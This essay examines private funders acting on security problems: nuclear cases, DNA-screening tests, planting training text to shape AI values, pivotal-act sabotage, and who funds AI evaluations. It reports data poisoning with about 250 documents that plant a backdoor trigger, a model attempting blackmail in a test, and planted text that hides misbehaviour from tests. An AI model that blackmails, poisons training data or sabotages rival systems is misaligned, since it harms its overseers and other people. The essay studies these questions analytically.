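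The project showed that the equipment worked. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site to demonstrate how sensitive the stations were. The political effect is harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times editorial *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the private expedition shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. Amramina and Pilipenko's *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American project") credits the work with getting stalled talks moving, partly because scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had not exceeded the size limit, contrary to its critics' claims.

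But the Soviet government already wanted a ban and had its own reasons to look open. One of the American seismologists said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he had "a strong suspicion" the Soviets had motives beyond science. He distanced himself from NRDC's politics but thought the measurements were worth making anyway. NRDC weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban, but it did not get the ban it wanted, and the United States went on testing until 1992.

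It helped that NRDC was private. The Soviet government could admit a few university scientists despite its usual dislike of foreign inspection, and could send them home without breaking a treaty. The US government did not have to concede anything about a test ban.

### Removing bomb material from Vinca

In 2002 a research institute at Vinca, near Belgrade, held 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least two nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and Yugoslavia agreed that terrorists could steal it. Yugoslavia also had to deal with 2.4 tons of highly radioactive spent fuel at the site, and it needed help to dismantle an old reactor there.

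American programmes against the spread of nuclear weapons could pay to remove the uranium from Yugoslavia but not to clean up the reactor. The US government "lacks the authority to fund such work", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Comprehensive Update of HEU Resources Now Available*. It therefore asked the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private foundation then led by the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn, to contribute. On 23 August 2002, NTI announced that it would commit up to $5 million to the clean-up (NTI, 2002). The clean-up was what mattered most to Yugoslavia, which then agreed to let the uranium go.

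Governments did all the dangerous work. *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (Kerr, 2002) describes how Russian and American monitors watched workers repack the uranium, Yugoslav special police and soldiers guarded the convoy to the airport, and a Russian aircraft flew it to a plant in Russia. The State Department spent nearly $3 million, according to UPI (2002), and the Department of Energy helped pay to dilute the uranium so that it could not be used in weapons. State Department officials called NTI's contribution "key to the project's success". They had reason to be gracious to a donor, but they were also admitting that the government could not have made the deal alone.

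In April 2008 the European Commission agreed to provide $8.63 million for the clean-up, which was still $25 million short, according to Scoop's *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead* (2008). The last spent fuel left in December 2010, more than eight years after the uranium was removed. NTI's money was a small part of the total cost, but it came early enough to get the most dangerous material out. Yugoslavia took a risk in accepting it, because NTI had no way to make anyone else pay the rest.

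Congress controls the executive branch partly by deciding what it may spend money on. An official who asks a donor to pay for what Congress has not funded bypasses that control. Few people would object to this at Vinca, where everyone wanted the reactor cleaned up. But in the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration raised private and foreign money for rebels in Nicaragua after Congress had cut off their funding. A foundation that receives such a request should find out whether Congress refused the expense or never considered it.

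### A conditional pledge for a fuel bank

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. The plants that make it can also make bomb material, so other governments worry when a country builds one. A country that fears losing its foreign fuel supply still has a good reason to build one. Diplomats had discussed for decades whether an international fuel reserve would reassure such countries, but nobody had created one.

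In September 2006 NTI offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a uranium reserve run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's account lists two conditions to be met within two years. The agency had to approve the reserve, and its member states had to contribute another $100 million or the equivalent in uranium. NTI left everything else to the agency and its members, including where to put the reserve and who could buy from it. Rediff (2006) reported that Buffett called creating the reserve "inherently a governmental responsibility" but hoped his pledge would help governments to start.

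Several governments matched it. NTI's *Warren E. Buffett* lists $50 million from the United States, $32 million from the European Union, $10 million from the United Arab Emirates and $5 million from Norway. Kuwait's contribution more than covered the remaining $3 million. The agency's 35-member board approved the bank in December 2010, according to The Moscow Times' *UN to Start Uranium Bank* (2010). NTI's deadline had passed more than two years earlier, but it kept the offer open. If NTI had enforced the deadline, the bank would have lost a third of its $150 million fund.

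The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. Power World Analysis' *IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank Launches in Kazakhstan* describes it as the first that no single country controls. NTI's *International IAEA LEU Bank* credits the pledge with helping to end "years of stagnation". That is probably right, since governments had long discussed the idea without paying for it. The project was still slow, even with private money, because the board's members had to agree. Some developing countries feared that richer states would use the bank as an excuse to deny them enrichment plants of their own.

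NTI and Buffett gave up control over the bank's design, but they had already chosen which idea governments would discuss. It is also unclear how much the bank has slowed the spread of weapons technology. Supporters had countries such as Iran in mind, but Iran kept enriching uranium. To show that the bank worked, someone would have to find a country that wanted its own enrichment plant and changed its mind because of the bank.

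### Ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus

Laboratories can buy DNA made to order. Many suppliers check the order and the customer to stop anyone from using the service to obtain a dangerous virus. In 2023 these checks were voluntary in the United States. Members of an industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, carry them out on an estimated 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. A supplier has little reason to advertise weaknesses in its own checks. The White House did not tell officials to develop ways of testing the checks until autumn 2023.

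Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had his team test the checks used by suppliers of genetic material. The team ordered pieces of the influenza virus that killed over 50 million people after 1918, but did not set out to make the virus. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped what the team ordered. The team also obtained the genetic material for ricin, a poison, according to an account carried by UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska.

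Esvelt testified that the team had the FBI's approval, so the bureau knew about the orders beforehand. Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026) describes two graduate students working "under FBI supervision", which would also make the bureau partly responsible for how the team handled the material. Esvelt's account is safer to rely on because he led the work and was addressing the Senate. In either case, the FBI could not consent for the suppliers, and the test would have shown little if the suppliers had known about it in advance.

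Esvelt then told the public, arguing in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that buying the material for this virus without authorisation should be "exceedingly hard". Publishing the failure put pressure on the suppliers and on Congress. Checks cost money, and a careful company can lose customers to a careless one, so suppliers had little reason to improve unless buyers or the law demanded it. Legislators were also unlikely to act on a result they didn't know about.

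But anyone planning an attack could learn from the announcement that the checks were weak, long before anyone had fixed them. Disclosure deadlines like Project Zero's suit this case badly because dozens of competing DNA suppliers cannot repair their checks together.

People also disagree about how worrying the result is. Esvelt told the Senate that thousands of skilled people could now make infectious viruses from DNA they can buy. But an academic team may pass customer checks that would stop a stranger, and even with the right material, making a virus still takes difficult laboratory work. Beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial, working with harmless substitutes, mostly failed at that work. Esvelt also said that the 1918 virus might not cause a pandemic today, but it would be unwise to take the chance.

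Publishing the failure rate was defensible because it gave legislators a reason to act without giving an attacker much information. Federal researchers had already published the virus's genetic sequence in 2005. Publishing exactly how the orders got through would be much harder to justify while the weaknesses remained.

The American research consortium EBRC has since planned a less adversarial version, described in *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers, law enforcement and biosecurity experts help decide what to test. A separate team then submits orders through the suppliers' normal channels, and EBRC analyses the results. A supplier can agree to the testing without knowing which order is the test. AI developers could accept unannounced tests of their public models on the same basis.

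### Rules that depend on who pays

American registration rules for listed pathogens apply no matter who funds the work. Rules on experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, have mostly been conditions of federal funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the policies in force before May 2025 did not cover research without federal money. If a foundation had paid a company with no federal grants to make an unlisted virus spread more easily, those policies would not have required government review of the experiment.

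On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, to close this gap. He gave officials until 1 November to produce a strategy for tracking and limiting dangerous research that has no federal funding. Where they lacked the legal power to carry it out, they had to propose legislation by the same date.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, more than eight months after that deadline, banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all such work would take a new statute. It left privately funded research for a working group to "explore", which the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described as the position on 17 November.

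The July policy affects some private money because it applies to whole institutions. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research, including projects that a foundation or company pays for. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any privately funded work that is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. A university that fails to do so could lose its federal grants for up to five years. The funding ban does not extend to the private projects, though the government strongly encourages universities to plan for stopping such work.

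A foundation could therefore fund the same experiment at a large university, where the government would hear about it, or at a company with no federal funding, where it might not. The policy only encourages such a company to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that without it, federal money may be harder to get later, which matters little to a company that never intends to apply.

The public may also learn little from these reports about which foundations are paying for risky research, even though officials may be able to see this. Trump's order called for a public source of information that would include privately funded projects where the law allowed. But under the July policy, agencies treat what universities report about such projects as confidential business information "as appropriate".

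Some oppose extending these rules. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the July policy defines the forbidden research so broadly that it will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spent more on safe facilities and training. If the definitions are too broad, a statute covering private research would extend the problem to that research, but it would also stop people from avoiding the rules by finding a private donor.

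Other agencies still tie their rules to federal funding. In August 2026 the NIH (2026), the government's main funder of medical research, proposed widening its laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to most research on dangerous biological material. The rules would still apply only to institutions it funds.

The government has taken the same approach to synthetic DNA. The May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise the screening rules, but the new policy was not in place until autumn 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls the system workable and notes that Congress already has a text that would extend it to everyone. A rule that covers only federal grantees gives suppliers a commercial reason to check orders, because they would otherwise lose those customers, but a less careful supplier can still sell to everyone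 else.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusually broad support for a law, including from both parties and the industry, but says gridlock in Congress is an obstacle. She also warns that regulated companies could gain too much influence over the rules. Three years after Esvelt's test, an American supplier without federally funded customers could still decide for itself how carefully to check an order.

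Until Congress acts, a foundation can write the federal conditions into its own grants, including independent review before work starts and a duty to stop if an experiment proves more dangerous than expected. But voluntary conditions can't replace a law, because a researcher who dislikes them can look for another donor.

The July policy also treats computer work differently from laboratory work. A federally funded researcher may use AI models to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once the researcher plans to make the agent. The ban therefore does not cover asking an AI model for dangerous designs, though publishing the answers could be dangerous.

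### Whether private bodies need a government behind them

These cases suggest that private bodies do well when they supply something a government lacks and the government keeps the legal authority. At Vinca, they provided funding that officials could not provide themselves. For the fuel bank, they made a large first contribution that governments had to match. NRDC supplied trust and speed, and Esvelt's team was willing to embarrass an industry.

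NRDC fits this pattern least well, because it helped the Soviet Union to challenge the declared policy of the US government. It needed permission from the Soviet government, which controlled the ground, but as an American organisation it answered to the US government. Those who think foreign policy belongs to elected governments can reasonably object. The Logan Act, an American law of 1799, forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, though no court has ever convicted anyone under it. NRDC's defenders can answer that it collected measurements, which both governments could check, and made no promises on America's behalf.

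The DNA suppliers' association is a stronger counter-example. Its members set up checks across most of their industry before any law required them, so a private arrangement can evidently cover a large share of a market without government backing. But the association cannot compel suppliers outside it, and Esvelt's results show that checks can fail even where they are in place.

Government authority did not guarantee success either. At Vinca, governments and donors needed eight years to finish the clean-up. In the influenza test, the FBI could approve the orders, but neither it nor Esvelt could make suppliers improve. Congress has still not fixed the weakness his team found, though it has had far more time than the team needed to find it. Private money can also create a danger that a government then has to control. This may happen when a donor funds risky pathogen research that no federal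 agency reviews. Some privately funded climate experiments have raised similar concerns.

Four cases are too few to show how often such projects succeed, and much of the history of two of them comes from NTI itself. A foundation has more reason to write about a pledge that other donors matched than about one they ignored. The State Department's statement is better evidence of NTI's importance at Vinca, because the department was the one that needed the money.

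The fuel bank would be the easiest of these projects to copy for AI. A foundation could offer to pay part of the cost of a secure public testing laboratory, on condition that a government approves it, pays the rest and decides how to run it. This could help CAISSI, which has a small budget. Vinca would be much harder to copy, because no donor can give AISI or CAISSI the kind of authority over developers that governments had over the Vinca operation. The governments that made that deal controlled the institute, the soldiers and the aircraft, so the uranium left within days of their agreement.

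## May a private funder act on AI systems it does not own?

A foundation that wants an AI model to behave differently normally has to persuade the model's developer. It can also bypass the developer by publishing text on the internet, where anyone can publish and where developers get most of their training text.

In 2025 the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce roughly five thousand novels "about AI going well" (*ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, had once suggested something similar as a joke. The grant paid for the computing, but nobody had yet worked out how to get the novels into a developer's training data.

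### Five thousand novels

A language model learns by predicting text, so if most of the AIs in its training text are treacherous, it may act treacherously when a user tells it that it is an AI. Silverbook guessed in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* that training sets held about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaved in 70 per cent of it. Since a model could write a book for a few dollars, he thought $7,000 would double the amount of fiction about good AI. He doubted his own plan, writing that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed", but said he would probably pay for it himself if nobody else did.

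Silverbook's team finished the novels and published them as one free download. Most retell old plots, according to his progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with a helpful AI that never turns on him. Silverbook said staff at some AI companies were already experimenting with the novels. He then worked with Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge that trains small models to study such questions, on 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who always help people. The idea was to tell a model that it was one of these beings, and so avoid AI's bad reputation. The original plan was to flood the internet, but the project instead produced a set of labelled files for researchers.

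Other groups have used the method to promote particular values. CaML, which wants AI to care about all sentient beings, and a partner organisation set up a website where anyone could generate stories and essays about AI systems protecting animals or digital minds. They offered $5,000 in prizes for the best pieces and planned to offer the collection to AI companies.

### What the text did to small models

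In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text has any effect. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, in which an AI is tempted to misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers, but does the right thing.

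The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good and a bad course of action. The ordinary model chose the bad one 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the extra documents 9 per cent. The researchers had written the documents around these same situations, so they also tested both models on questions with no matching documents. On those questions, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent.

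Developers train a model further before release so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. After a simple version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34 per cent of the time and the other model 9 per cent. The difference had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25.

The effect of a given text is harder to predict than these figures might lead one to think. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra documents about AIs behaving badly. At first it did slightly worse than the ordinary model, but after the further training it did better, choosing badly 21 per cent of the time against the ordinary model's 34 per cent. When the researchers added these documents only near the end of the main training, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after the further training. They suggest that early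 exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later, but they have no firm explanation.

Tice and colleagues tried 5,219 of the retold novels and nearly 29,000 of the angel stories, and report in an appendix that both helped much less than the purpose-written documents. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, while the purpose-written documents were short, dense and similar to the test. Silverbook's second report, *Special Persona Training*, calls the angel experiment mildly positive, but he had become more pessimistic about fiction. Blunt, repetitive statements that the angels are always good seemed to work better than stories about them.

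These models were also small, well behind current ones, and answered multiple-choice questions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), by researchers at Arcadia Impact and Resolution, tested models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers found that such text could steer a model's motives in simple cases, but they did not think the public evidence was enough to say that such text solves the main difficulties of making powerful AI safe.

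### Text scattered on the open web

None of these experiments involved putting text on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it. Tice and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, where they made up 1 per cent of the total. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so 1 per cent would be 150 billion. The novels and angel stories that Tice and colleagues used come to about 1.2 billion tokens, less than 0.01 per cent of Llama 3's training data. Developers also filter out text that looks repetitive or low in quality, and these filters would probably remove many machine-written novels.

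Smaller amounts of text might still matter. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and other institutions found that about 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. That is a much narrower change than improving a model's character, but nobody has established how much text it takes to change a model's character.

A developer has none of these problems, because it can put what it likes into its own training data. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed internet text portraying AI as evil for an earlier model's attempts at blackmail in a test. Anthropic reports that training on documents about the principles it wants its Claude models to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, improved Claude's behaviour even in tests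 that looked nothing like them. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its account suggests that fiction may have a larger effect in a large model, when combined with documents about principles, than it did for Tice and colleagues. It also suggests that a funder with a good dataset would do better to give it to a developer than to leave it on a website.

### Does anyone need permission to publish a story?

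Publishing Silverbook's novels does not seem to have wronged anyone. Nobody needs an AI company's permission to write a novel about a kind robot, and AI companies have seldom asked novelists for permission to train on their books. Silverbook's novels are also openly labelled, so a developer that doesn't want them can leave out the collection.

The purpose-written documents that worked better are more of a problem. Tice and colleagues had models write nearly 15 million of them, including news articles, research papers and textbook chapters, about things no AI had done. In a laboratory, these mislead only the model. If a funder paid to post them unlabelled across the web, they would also mislead people, including anyone trying to find out how AI systems behave. The freedom to publish fiction doesn't cover passing off millions of invented news reports as real.

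Planted text could also spoil other people's tests. Anthropic found that training a model on situations like those in a test improved the model's score on that test but not on different ones. It calls this risky because the misbehaviour becomes harder to detect without becoming much rarer. If text planted by an outsider had the same effect, neither the developer nor a private evaluator would know to allow for it.

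A developer offered a dataset can read it, compare small models trained with and without it, and turn it down. If the developer uses it, they are responsible for the result. With planted text, nobody has agreed to its use, and users who notice strange behaviour in a model can't find out where it came from.

A funder can get most of the benefit of publishing openly while avoiding these problems. It can require grantees to say who paid for the text and what it is meant to do, and to put a unique string of characters in every document so that developers can find and remove the documents. Designers of AI tests already use such strings to keep their questions out of training data. Grantees should also avoid writing about situations taken from known tests.

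### Whose values

Nearly everyone wants an AI that doesn't deceive its developers. People agree much less about how to weigh a hen's suffering against the price of eggs, or whether a computer program can suffer.

CaML's *Our Research* reports that, in CaML's own tests, a model trained on text about animal welfare scored 11 percentage points higher on concern for animals than a model trained on text about urban density. It reports that the animal welfare text also made the model more compassionate towards people. CaML argues that leaving training data unchanged isn't neutral, because the internet has far less text about animal welfare than human welfare, and models pick up that bias. It also says it wants models to stay uncertain about moral questions, so that no set of values becomes permanent.

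The point about neutrality is fair, but a trade association of meat producers could make it too, and could afford far more text. If each side pays for more documents to drown out the other, the richer side will probably win, and developers will have more propaganda to filter.

Consent matters more here because the method's effects may survive later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), CaML's paper, argues that such training may not remove a habit that looks consistent with being a good assistant. A model might therefore keep favouring vegetarian recipes after its developer's usual training, even though the developer neither chose this tendency nor noticed it. A developer that has agreed to the text can at least look for such effects and tell its customers about them.

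Developers also choose their models' values without asking the public, but they can publish those choices. Anthropic did so in January 2026 with an updated "constitution" for Claude, which Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes as setting out how the model should reason about values. Readers can object to particular passages, and customers can switch to another developer. They can't respond in these ways to a funder that scatters text on the web in secret.

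### Forcing a system to stop

Disabling a developer's system is the most extreme of the four kinds of intervention, and the developer cannot ignore it the way it could ignore a dataset.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that people should not even plan to destroy other teams' AI hardware. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first team to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, should use it for this purpose, perhaps with tiny robots or by hacking. They believed that AGI could kill everyone if its makers get it wrong, and that if the other teams are allowed to carry on, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one.

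Critch agreed with the first two steps but not with the conclusion. He thought the argument for sabotage relied on the assumption that the team has to do everything alone. He argued that long before a successful team had an AGI, it would have other surprising technology that it could show to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help to regulate everyone.

Critch also thought the plan would do damage even if nobody carried it out. The team would need to hire people who were comfortable attacking others. Other organisations would not want to work with it, and its own members would distrust newcomers. Some staff would leave and talk about the plan, and rival developers, afraid for their machines and even their own safety, would then rush and take more risks. Critch did want humanity to be able to shut down a runaway AI, for instance with devices that disable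 chips without explosives, but he did not want AI developers to be the ones preparing to do it.

Most of this also applies to foundations. If a foundation became known for funding sabotage, developers would have good reason to deny access to every evaluator it funded.

One reader replied to Critch that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". This reader thought that people who favour acting alone know the drawbacks, but don't believe that the United Nations or anyone else will act in time. Another reader doubted the second step of the argument, because a safe AGI might protect people by developing vaccines or deterring attacks, without shutting down anybody's project.

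The disagreement is largely about whether institutions will respond to evidence. Since 2022 they have responded somewhat, but slowly. California's expert panel proposed an emergency shutdown power only after AI agents had broken into real companies, and the state still has to legislate. The pessimists may be right about governments, but a private group that broke into a data centre would still be committing a crime based on its own guess about the danger. Like a victim who hacks back, it might also hit the wrong machine. If an agent were running loose on a server, the group could call the server's owner, the hosting company or the police. Acting alone would be justified only if all of them were unreachable or unwilling to help and the group was right about the danger.

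### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning funders who think carefully can still do harm if enough of them decide separately. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that any one of n funders could pay for it. Each funder studies it alone and has a probability p of wrongly approving it. The chance that a given funder correctly says no is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

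1 − (1 − p)^n

If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing the harmful project, the chance that at least one of five funders backs it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. With twenty funders, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. The risk rises even though no funder has become more careless, because the most mistaken funder decides whether the project is backed. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has overestimated what the item is worth.

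The result changes a great deal if funders share their errors or consult each other:

| Number of funders | Each decides alone | Discussion halves each funder's error | All follow one adviser | All obey a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 10% | Under 0.001% |

The formula assumes that funders make mistakes independently. In a small field, though, they often read the same reports and ask the same experts. If they all follow one adviser who is wrong one time in ten, the risk stays at 10 per cent however many funders there are. If twenty funders follow four independent advisers, each wrong that often, the risk is 34 per cent. Philanthropic money for AI safety comes mainly from Coefficient Giving and its main partner, so the number of independent judgements may be small. That weakens the curse, but it also means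 that when the common source is wrong, all the funders agree and find their agreement reassuring.

Even if discussion halves each funder's chance of wrongly backing a project, there is still a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty funders deciding separately will back it. A vote works far better because several funders have to be wrong at once. But it works only if the funders judge independently before voting and the losers accept the result, and a funder who does not take part can still pay for the project.

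Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't consult others should be more cautious. A funder can ask why none of the other nineteen funders has paid for the project if it is so good. In one of their worked examples, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but one of four people who could act should do so only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

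Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite mistake. If any of five funders can block a good project, and each independently and wrongly objects one time in ten, the group will block it 41 per cent of the time. A vote could also be biased in favour of a risky project if the voters are the funders able to pay for it, since they may have prepared for it because they already liked the idea. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of giving a vote to the people the project would affect, but don't settle the question.

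They also discuss an awkward case, Daniel Ellsberg's 1971 leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the war in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak, yet many people now think he was right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds other people who defied those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape. It argues that society already discourages independent action too much, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. A commenter there offered a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would let people disagree freely until they do something others can't undo.

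Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist can put forward a doubtful drug because later trials will probably catch its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as he says they are for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. Asking whether such protections exist seems a better guide than a general rule for or against acting alone. A developer can still reject a story that a funder publishes openly, but a funder that releases a dangerous dataset has no later check to rely on.

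The number of people who could act also depends on the cost. Very few organisations could build a laboratory for testing dangerous pathogens, so a handful of funders could agree on rules for such laboratories. But almost anyone can raise $5,000 for training text, and Silverbook would probably have gone ahead without the ACX grant. An agreement among foundations would do little to control projects this cheap, so developers have to provide most of the protection by checking their training data.

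### Private attempts to cool the planet

Bostrom and colleagues also imagine twenty countries that could each attempt solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by releasing particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide not to and one goes ahead. Private groups have begun trying solar geoengineering on a very small scale.

Harvard University's SCoPEx project, which drew partly on private donations, planned to release a little calcium carbonate dust from a balloon and measure what happened. Its first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have tested the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, were among those who opposed it. They said the idea went against their view of the Earth and would not address the causes of climate change, according to Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. Harvard's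 independent advisory committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

The physical risk from that flight was tiny. The opponents objected to where the research was leading and to outsiders choosing their region for it. The same thing happened in Alameda, California, in 2024, when researchers sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. Residents complained that nobody had consulted them, and the experiment soon stopped.

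In 2022 the founders of the American company Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without waiting for public agreement. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such outdoor experiments, a ban that would also stop more careful researchers. The company carried on in the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to pay for more balloons.

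In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company. The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’* reports that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, has since called geoengineering a "terrible idea", but said that a large release would violate the Clean Air Act much more clearly than a balloon with a little sulphur dioxide in it. Florida and Tennessee have banned geoengineering. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no federal order for the company to stop as of December 2026. According to its own unaudited figures, the company gained 36 customers in November and had $527,318 left, enough for 13 months.

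Make Sunsets, which consulted nobody, is still flying balloons, although Harvard's project, which had an advisory committee, has ended. Opponents could stop Harvard's flight because it needed a launch site and Harvard cared about its reputation. Make Sunsets needs only balloons, gas and customers, and its releases are so small that the law barely covers them. Much the same would be true of a group planting text on the web. The people most likely to listen to objections are those who were already being careful, so a funder can't rely on public disapproval to stop the others.

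Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has taken another approach. It has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments to be its customers, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Governments can therefore refuse, much as a developer can refuse a dataset. But Stardust's investors will make money only if some government agrees, and one might be enough. Lazard (2026) warns in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue such technologies for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. Consent from one government is better than none, but the particles would also affect countries that hadn't agreed.

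## Who pays for this work, and does the source of the money change the findings?

A government considering buying Stardust's particles would be unwise to rely only on safety tests that Stardust paid for. Readers of AI model evaluations have the same reason to ask who paid for them. Usually the developer paid, because it tested the model itself.

### What 75 system cards show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for advanced models. It then traced each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for outsiders, or roughly two per card.

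The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Foundations, companies and governments all funded outside work, but a small group of them provided most of the money. The researchers found that this concentration was significantly greater than expected by chance. That is an easy test to pass, because nobody expects grants to be distributed at random and any young field has few specialist donors.

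The study covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclosed. If a developer omitted an outside evaluation from its system card, the researchers could not count it, so the true share of outside work may be higher than 32 per cent. The study probably also understates the ties between developers and evaluators, because it misses any undisclosed payments. A simple count also gives a set of written questions the same weight as weeks of expert attacks on a model.

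*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws partly on its authors' own experience, also describes a field with few evaluators. A small number of specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as AISI, do the work. Many of the private evaluators concentrate on particular risks.

### The main flows of money

Coefficient Giving is one of the field's largest donors. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts its giving so far at $7 billion, across causes that include global health and animal welfare.

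| Recipient | Who pays | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36.6 million | One grant, November 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million | June 2022 to October 2026 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic | Fees, amounts not listed | 2024 to 2026 |
| METR | Many donors, none of them AI companies | About $71 million in commitments | Six months to August 2026 |
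| Irregular | Developers | Fees, amounts not public | Continuing |
| Researchers in AISI's Alignment Project | Governments, foundations, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | £27 million | Since July 2025 |

Redwood's $36 million grant pays for research on controlling AI systems and on models that fake good behaviour during training, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The grant is nearly four times the $9.42 million total of four early grants to Redwood that Open Philanthropy, which has since changed its name, recommended.

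Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI and tests models, particularly in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date and size of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's grants make up about 96 per cent of the total, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has said that many of its leading grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any one source. Epoch AI depends on one source far more than that, at least for donations.

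Epoch AI also earns fees, which reduce Coefficient Giving's share of its income, but readers can't see how large they are. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, built a mathematics test for OpenAI and run a small pilot for Anthropic. Its other clients include the British government, the EU AI Office and investment firms. Epoch AI says it charges at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients. Before taking on a client, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

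METR refuses money from AI companies and now also turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it used to accept some. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had secured around $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing center, though donors may pay it over several years. METR's first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme based at TED, which runs the TED talks. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the scheme raised about $38 million for METR's joint work with the research organisation RAND, and METR received about $17 million of that.

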